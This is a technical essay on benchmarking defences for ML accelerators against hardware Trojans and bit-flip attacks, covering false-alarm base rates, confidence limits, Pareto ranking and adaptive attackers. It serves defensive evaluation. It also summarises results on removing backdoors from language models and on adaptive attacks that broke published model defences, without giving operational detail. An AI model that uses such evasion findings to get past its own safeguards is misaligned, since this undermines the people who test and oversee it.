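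Acceptable false-alarm rates differ even more. A scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate sends one clean design in 20 to an engineer for review, which may be acceptable. A monitor that raised a false alarm on 5% of inferences would be useless. The CIFAR-10 accelerator in the FINN-Tro experiments can process about 172 million images a day, so one false alarm per million inferences would mean about 172 interruptions a day.

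Scanners and monitors cover different threats. A scanner can't find a flipped weight, and many monitors can't find a Trojan that hasn't activated. A single table comparing them would need blank cells or an arbitrary way to convert between their scores.

Monitor results also depend on the workload. One of the 2025 checker's three versions missed more Trojans than the other two, according to the paper because parts of the test programs contained similar data. All monitors in a table should therefore run the same models on the same inputs.

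### Testing a combined defence from end to end

A buyer may well use both a scanner and a monitor, but their separate scores don't show how many attacks would get past both. Suppose the scanner misses 20% of attacks and the monitor misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 6% of attacks get past both. If the monitor misses everything that the scanner misses, the figure rises to 20%. If they never miss the same attack, it is zero.

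A joint test can measure the overlap between the scanner and the monitor. Each case starts with a complete system, which may have an infected accelerator, an altered model, both or neither. The scanner runs first, and the case ends if it raises an alarm. Otherwise the system runs with the monitor on, and the tester counts the wrong predictions before any alarm and measures accuracy afterwards. Clean systems go through the same steps, because either part of a combined defence can raise false alarms.

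A buyer who can afford only one defence could also run this test with the scanner alone and then with the monitor alone, and compare how many harmful predictions each lets through. The separate tables would still be needed because they show where a weak combination needs improvement.

### The measures

Not every measure applies to every class, but a defence should report all those that do:

| Measure | Definition | Figure to report with it |
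|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of infected or attacked cases that raise an alarm | Number of cases |
| False-alarm rate | Share of clean cases that raise an alarm; for a monitor, also alarms per million inferences | Results for each kind of harmless change |
| Location accuracy | Precision and recall for the gates, lines of code or weights that the defence marks | Number of infected cases with nothing marked |
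| Detection delay | Inferences between the start of the attack's effect and the alarm | Share of attacks with no alarm |
| Accuracy after recovery | Accuracy once the defence has responded | Accuracy under the same attack without the defence |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy of the protected system when nothing is wrong | Accuracy of the unprotected system |
| Cost | Extra area, power, latency and memory | Absolute figures, host accelerator and manufacturing process |

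For targeted attacks, the attack success rate should appear beside both accuracy figures, since a backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged.

Average detection delay can mislead if it covers only the attacks that raised an alarm. If one defence catches nine attacks in ten, each after 100 inferences, and another catches five in ten, each after ten inferences, the second looks ten times faster even though it misses half of the attacks. A tester could avoid this by reporting the share of all attacks caught within 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 inferences.

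A comparison table needs separate entries for detection and recovery because a defence can do well at one and fail at the other, as DeepDyve did after real bit flips. Their overheads may also differ. In the SANAI tests, a 500-flip attack reduced a ResNet-18 to 10.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and correction restored it to 94.9%. The hardware, which Rahaman and colleagues describe as a checker that detects flips, adds 0.41% to the area of an 8 by 8 systolic array and 0.63% to its dynamic power, without delaying the array. But the restored accuracy depends on correcting the flips, so the table should pair it with the overhead of the circuit that achieves it.

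For a defence that inspects design files, cost means computing time, memory and any commercial licences instead of chip area.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of infected designs and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones, and one design in 1,000 is infected. Among 100,000 designs, 100 contain a Trojan, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 4,995 of the 99,900 clean designs. The share of alarms that are true is

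$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

If one design in 100 were infected, 16% of alarms would be true. Nobody knows the real proportion of infected accelerator designs, so it is fairest to report the detection and false-alarm rates, which don't depend directly on that proportion, and then calculate the share of true alarms for several assumed proportions.

The problem is worse for detectors that label individual gates or connections. Whitten and colleagues recalculated the results of an earlier detector by Hasegawa and colleagues. The detector had found 82.6% of the Trojan gates in Trust-Hub circuits but had also flagged about half of the harmless gates, so only 5.13% of the flagged gates belonged to a Trojan. According to Popryho and colleagues, Trojan connections typically make up far less than 0.1% of an industrial design. In a design with a million connections, a 5% false-alarm rate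 would give an engineer about 50,000 harmless connections to check.

If one design in 1,000 is infected, a detector that catches 95% of infected designs needs a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be true. Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is this low takes far more clean designs than most tests include.

### What twenty clean designs can show

The 2025 ICCAD contest had 20 clean designs in its hidden set. Suppose a detector raises no alarm on any of 20 such designs. If its true false-alarm rate is $p$ and the designs are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

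$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%$$

A defence that raises no false alarms on 20 designs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, the one-sided 95% limit. The usual two-sided 95% interval extends to about 17%. The rule-based program LoRD raised one false alarm in 20, which gives a one-sided limit of about 22%.

To show that a defence's false-alarm rate is below 5%, a tester would need to run it on 59 clean designs without a false alarm. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 designs, and showing that it is below the 0.1% used in the previous calculation would take about 3,000.

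These figures assume that the test cases are independent, which may not be true for accelerators. Three hundred builds of the same accelerator show how a detector performs under different synthesis settings, but they give little evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar accelerator. If FINN, Gemmini and NVDLA are the only hosts, a detector that raises no alarm on any of them could still, by the same formula, fail on up to 63% of other accelerators. This is a good reason to add hosts, even small ones, and to report results for each host separately.

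### No single total

Suppose three run-time defences protect a classifier that is normally 90% accurate, with these invented results:

| Measure | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 78% | 76% |
| Runs with a false alarm | 1% | 12% | 15% |
| Accuracy after recovery | 45% | 74% | 72% |
| Extra area | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 142 | 136 | 128 |

The total adds detection and accuracy after recovery, then subtracts false alarms and extra area. A ranks first, although it leaves the classifier wrong more than half the time after an attack. If accuracy after recovery counts double, the totals become 187, 210 and 200 and A drops to last place, so the ranking depends on a choice of weights that is unrelated to the defences.

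A Pareto comparison needs no weights. It drops a defence only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here B beats C on all four measures, so it drops C. It keeps both A and B because each beats the other on at least one measure. An operator who can switch the accelerator off after an alarm would choose A, while one who has to keep it running would prefer B.

*The Seeker's Dilemma* takes a middle course, a single score with a weight that the user sets:

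$$\text{Confidence value} = \frac{1 - FP}{1/\alpha + FN}$$

$FP$ and $FN$ are the false-alarm and miss rates, and $\alpha$ is how many times worse the user considers a miss than a false alarm. Suppose one detector misses 30% of Trojans and raises no false alarms, while another misses 5% and raises false alarms on 30% of clean designs. The first scores higher when $\alpha = 1$, at 0.77 against 0.67, but the second scores higher when $\alpha = 10$, at 4.7 against 2.5. The score is useful to a buyer who knows the right $\alpha$, but a public table should give both rates so that each buyer can choose their own $\alpha$.

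Real results show the same conflict. Reese and colleagues reproduce a TrojAI leaderboard of seven attempts to remove backdoors from language models, ranked by the programme's combined fidelity score. After the top-ranked repair, attacks still succeeded 66% of the time, and the models scored 58% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The runner-up lowered attack success further, to 59%, but its models scored 52% on MMLU. Four of the seven entries are Pareto-optimal on these two measures.

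One of the four had the lowest attack success rate, 40.5%, but is hard to take seriously because its MMLU score was 25%, the same as guessing among four answers. A Pareto comparison always keeps the leader on any single measure, however bad its other results are, so defences need to meet minimum standards before being compared. The layout contest run by Knechtel and colleagues had such a standard in its timing and manufacturing rules. A suite could similarly require a clean accuracy within two points of the unprotected model's.

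### Attackers who respond to the defence

An adaptive attack is the hardest part of a fair test to organise, but there is strong evidence for including one. Much of it comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises three studies in which researchers designed new attacks on published defences. In the first study, the attacks evaded ten detection methods. In the second, they got round seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and in the third they weakened all 13 defences examined.

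Researchers may pick defences that look weak, so these numbers don't give the failure rate for defences in general. The seven-out-of-nine figure is the most informative because it covers one conference's accepted defences. Some approaches have held up, notably adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, though it scales poorly to large models.

Later work found the same pattern in other fields. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that its attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. In privacy research, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that attacks with simple adaptive changes revealed substantially more leakage of training data than attacks with fixed settings. None of these experiments involved hardware, but as in a Trojan or bit-flip test, the attacker can study the defence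 before acting. The few adaptive tests of hardware defences had similar results, including TrojanGYM's test of a Trojan detector and the adaptive attacks on Aegis.

The seven defences that failed in the second study all obscured the gradients that many attacks use to search for damaging changes. This stopped the search from finding such changes but did not remove them. A bit-flip defence could do the same, so the attacker should also be free to search without gradients, or to search an unprotected copy of the model and try the results on the protected one.

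For a fair comparison, each defence should face an attacker with:

- full knowledge of the defence except secret keys and random choices
- the same limit on flips or on changes to the circuit
- the same number of trials against the protected system
- the same software, sample data and, for generated Trojans, language model

The results of Sreekumar and colleagues show that the choice of language model matters. The limit on the attacker should be set in trials, not hours. Under a time limit, a defence that doubled the running time would halve the attacker's trials and look stronger only because it was slow.

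Even if the attacker gets the same number of trials against every defence, that may still be too few. The tester can check by giving the attacker ten times as many trials on a sample of cases. If the attacker's success rate rises noticeably, the original search had not converged, and the scores overstate how well the defences work.

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) adapts its attacks by raising the flip limit. The SANAI tests go further by including an attacker who knows the error-correcting code. That attacker needed 23 times as many errors to do the same damage as in an undefended model. Such a ratio is useful because it shows how much harder the defence makes an attack, rather than claiming that the defence can't be beaten. SANAI also depends on a secret key that scatters neighbouring weights among different codewords, so a full evaluation would also test it with the key leaked.

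### Tuning, repetition and failures

Teams should tune their defences on public cases only and freeze every threshold before the hidden test. A small change in training data can alter the result. HW2VEC, trained on 26 infected and 11 clean designs, detected up to 80% of the Trojans in a group of restructured circuits from *The Seeker's Dilemma*. With 16 more clean designs in the training set, it detected at most 20%. It also raised fewer false alarms, so the extra designs seem to have made it less likely to flag any circuit.

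Detectors would be easier to compare if they shared a false-alarm limit. Each team would set its detector's threshold to keep the false-alarm rate below, say, 1% on the public clean designs. The hidden test would then measure the detection rate and check whether the false-alarm rate was still within the limit. The protocol should also require all teams to use the same training data, or at least report results separately for teams that use their own.

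Many results vary from run to run because the attack search, training or circuit placement involves random choices. Five runs of the original bit-flip search on one model needed between 8 and 31 flips. Testers should repeat each experiment with different random seeds and report an interval as well as an average.

Intervals also affect the Pareto comparison. If defence B's detection rate of 78% came from 100 attacks, its 95% interval would run from about 69% to 85%, which includes C's 76%, so it would be premature to drop C. Testing both defences on the same 100 attacks helps, because the tester can look at the attacks that only one of them caught. If B caught two that C missed and C caught none that B missed, the difference would still be too small to trust, but counts of 20 and 2 would put B clearly ahead.

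A results table should list a detector's crashes separately from the Trojans it missed. Suppose a detector crashes on 80 of 100 infected designs and catches 18 of the other 20. Its detection rate is 90% excluding the crashes and 18% including them. The table should give both figures, because the first describes the method and the second describes what a user would get today. Attacks can fail too, and a Trojan that doesn't compile shouldn't count as a success for the detector, although Sreekumar and colleagues in effect counted it as one.

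### The cost of testing and the age of attacks

One objection is that few teams have the resources for all this. Adaptive attacks require skilled people, and *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a thorough test of a language-model defence should include human attackers as well as software.

Research on adversarial examples has partly answered the question of how to compare defences fairly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that called for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and checks that each attack had converged. AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, then put much of that advice into a standard test. Its settings are fixed and it checks convergence automatically, so a team can run it without designing an attack. The 2026 paper's AutoAttack tests used 1,024 images per model, not a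 whole validation set.

An accelerator suite could work in the same way. Every defence would first face a standard package of attacks, and specialists would then design an attack for each defence that survived. The standard stage need not take long for small models. A bit-flip search that tries 10,000 changes and measures each on 1,000 images needs 10 million inferences. At the 1,995 images per second of the FINN-Tro CIFAR-10 accelerator, that takes about 84 minutes, ignoring the time to load each change. A hundred such searches would occupy one board for about six days. Searches on large language models would take far longer, so the suite would have to run fewer of them, and the intervals would be wider.

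The standard package can't replace the specialists, because its authors wrote it before they saw the defence. A defence that passes only the first stage should have "not tested adaptively" beside its score.

Any fixed list of attacks also goes out of date. A buyer could learn very little from RA-BNN's strong 2021 scores once Galil and colleagues had published their sign-bit attack in 2025.

Benchmark maintainers should date each score and rerun old defences when a new attack appears. This requires working copies of the defences, so entrants should submit software that the maintainers can run and retrain, as TrojAI's teams did. *The Seeker's Dilemma* proposes using each benchmark set for three years, after which its makers would publish the answers. It also proposes that research groups around the world make and judge their own sets, so that no single judge could favour a detector.

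Old attacks should stay in the suite after newer ones arrive. They take few resources to run, and a defence that fails against one of them doesn't need a more resource-intensive test against a new attack.
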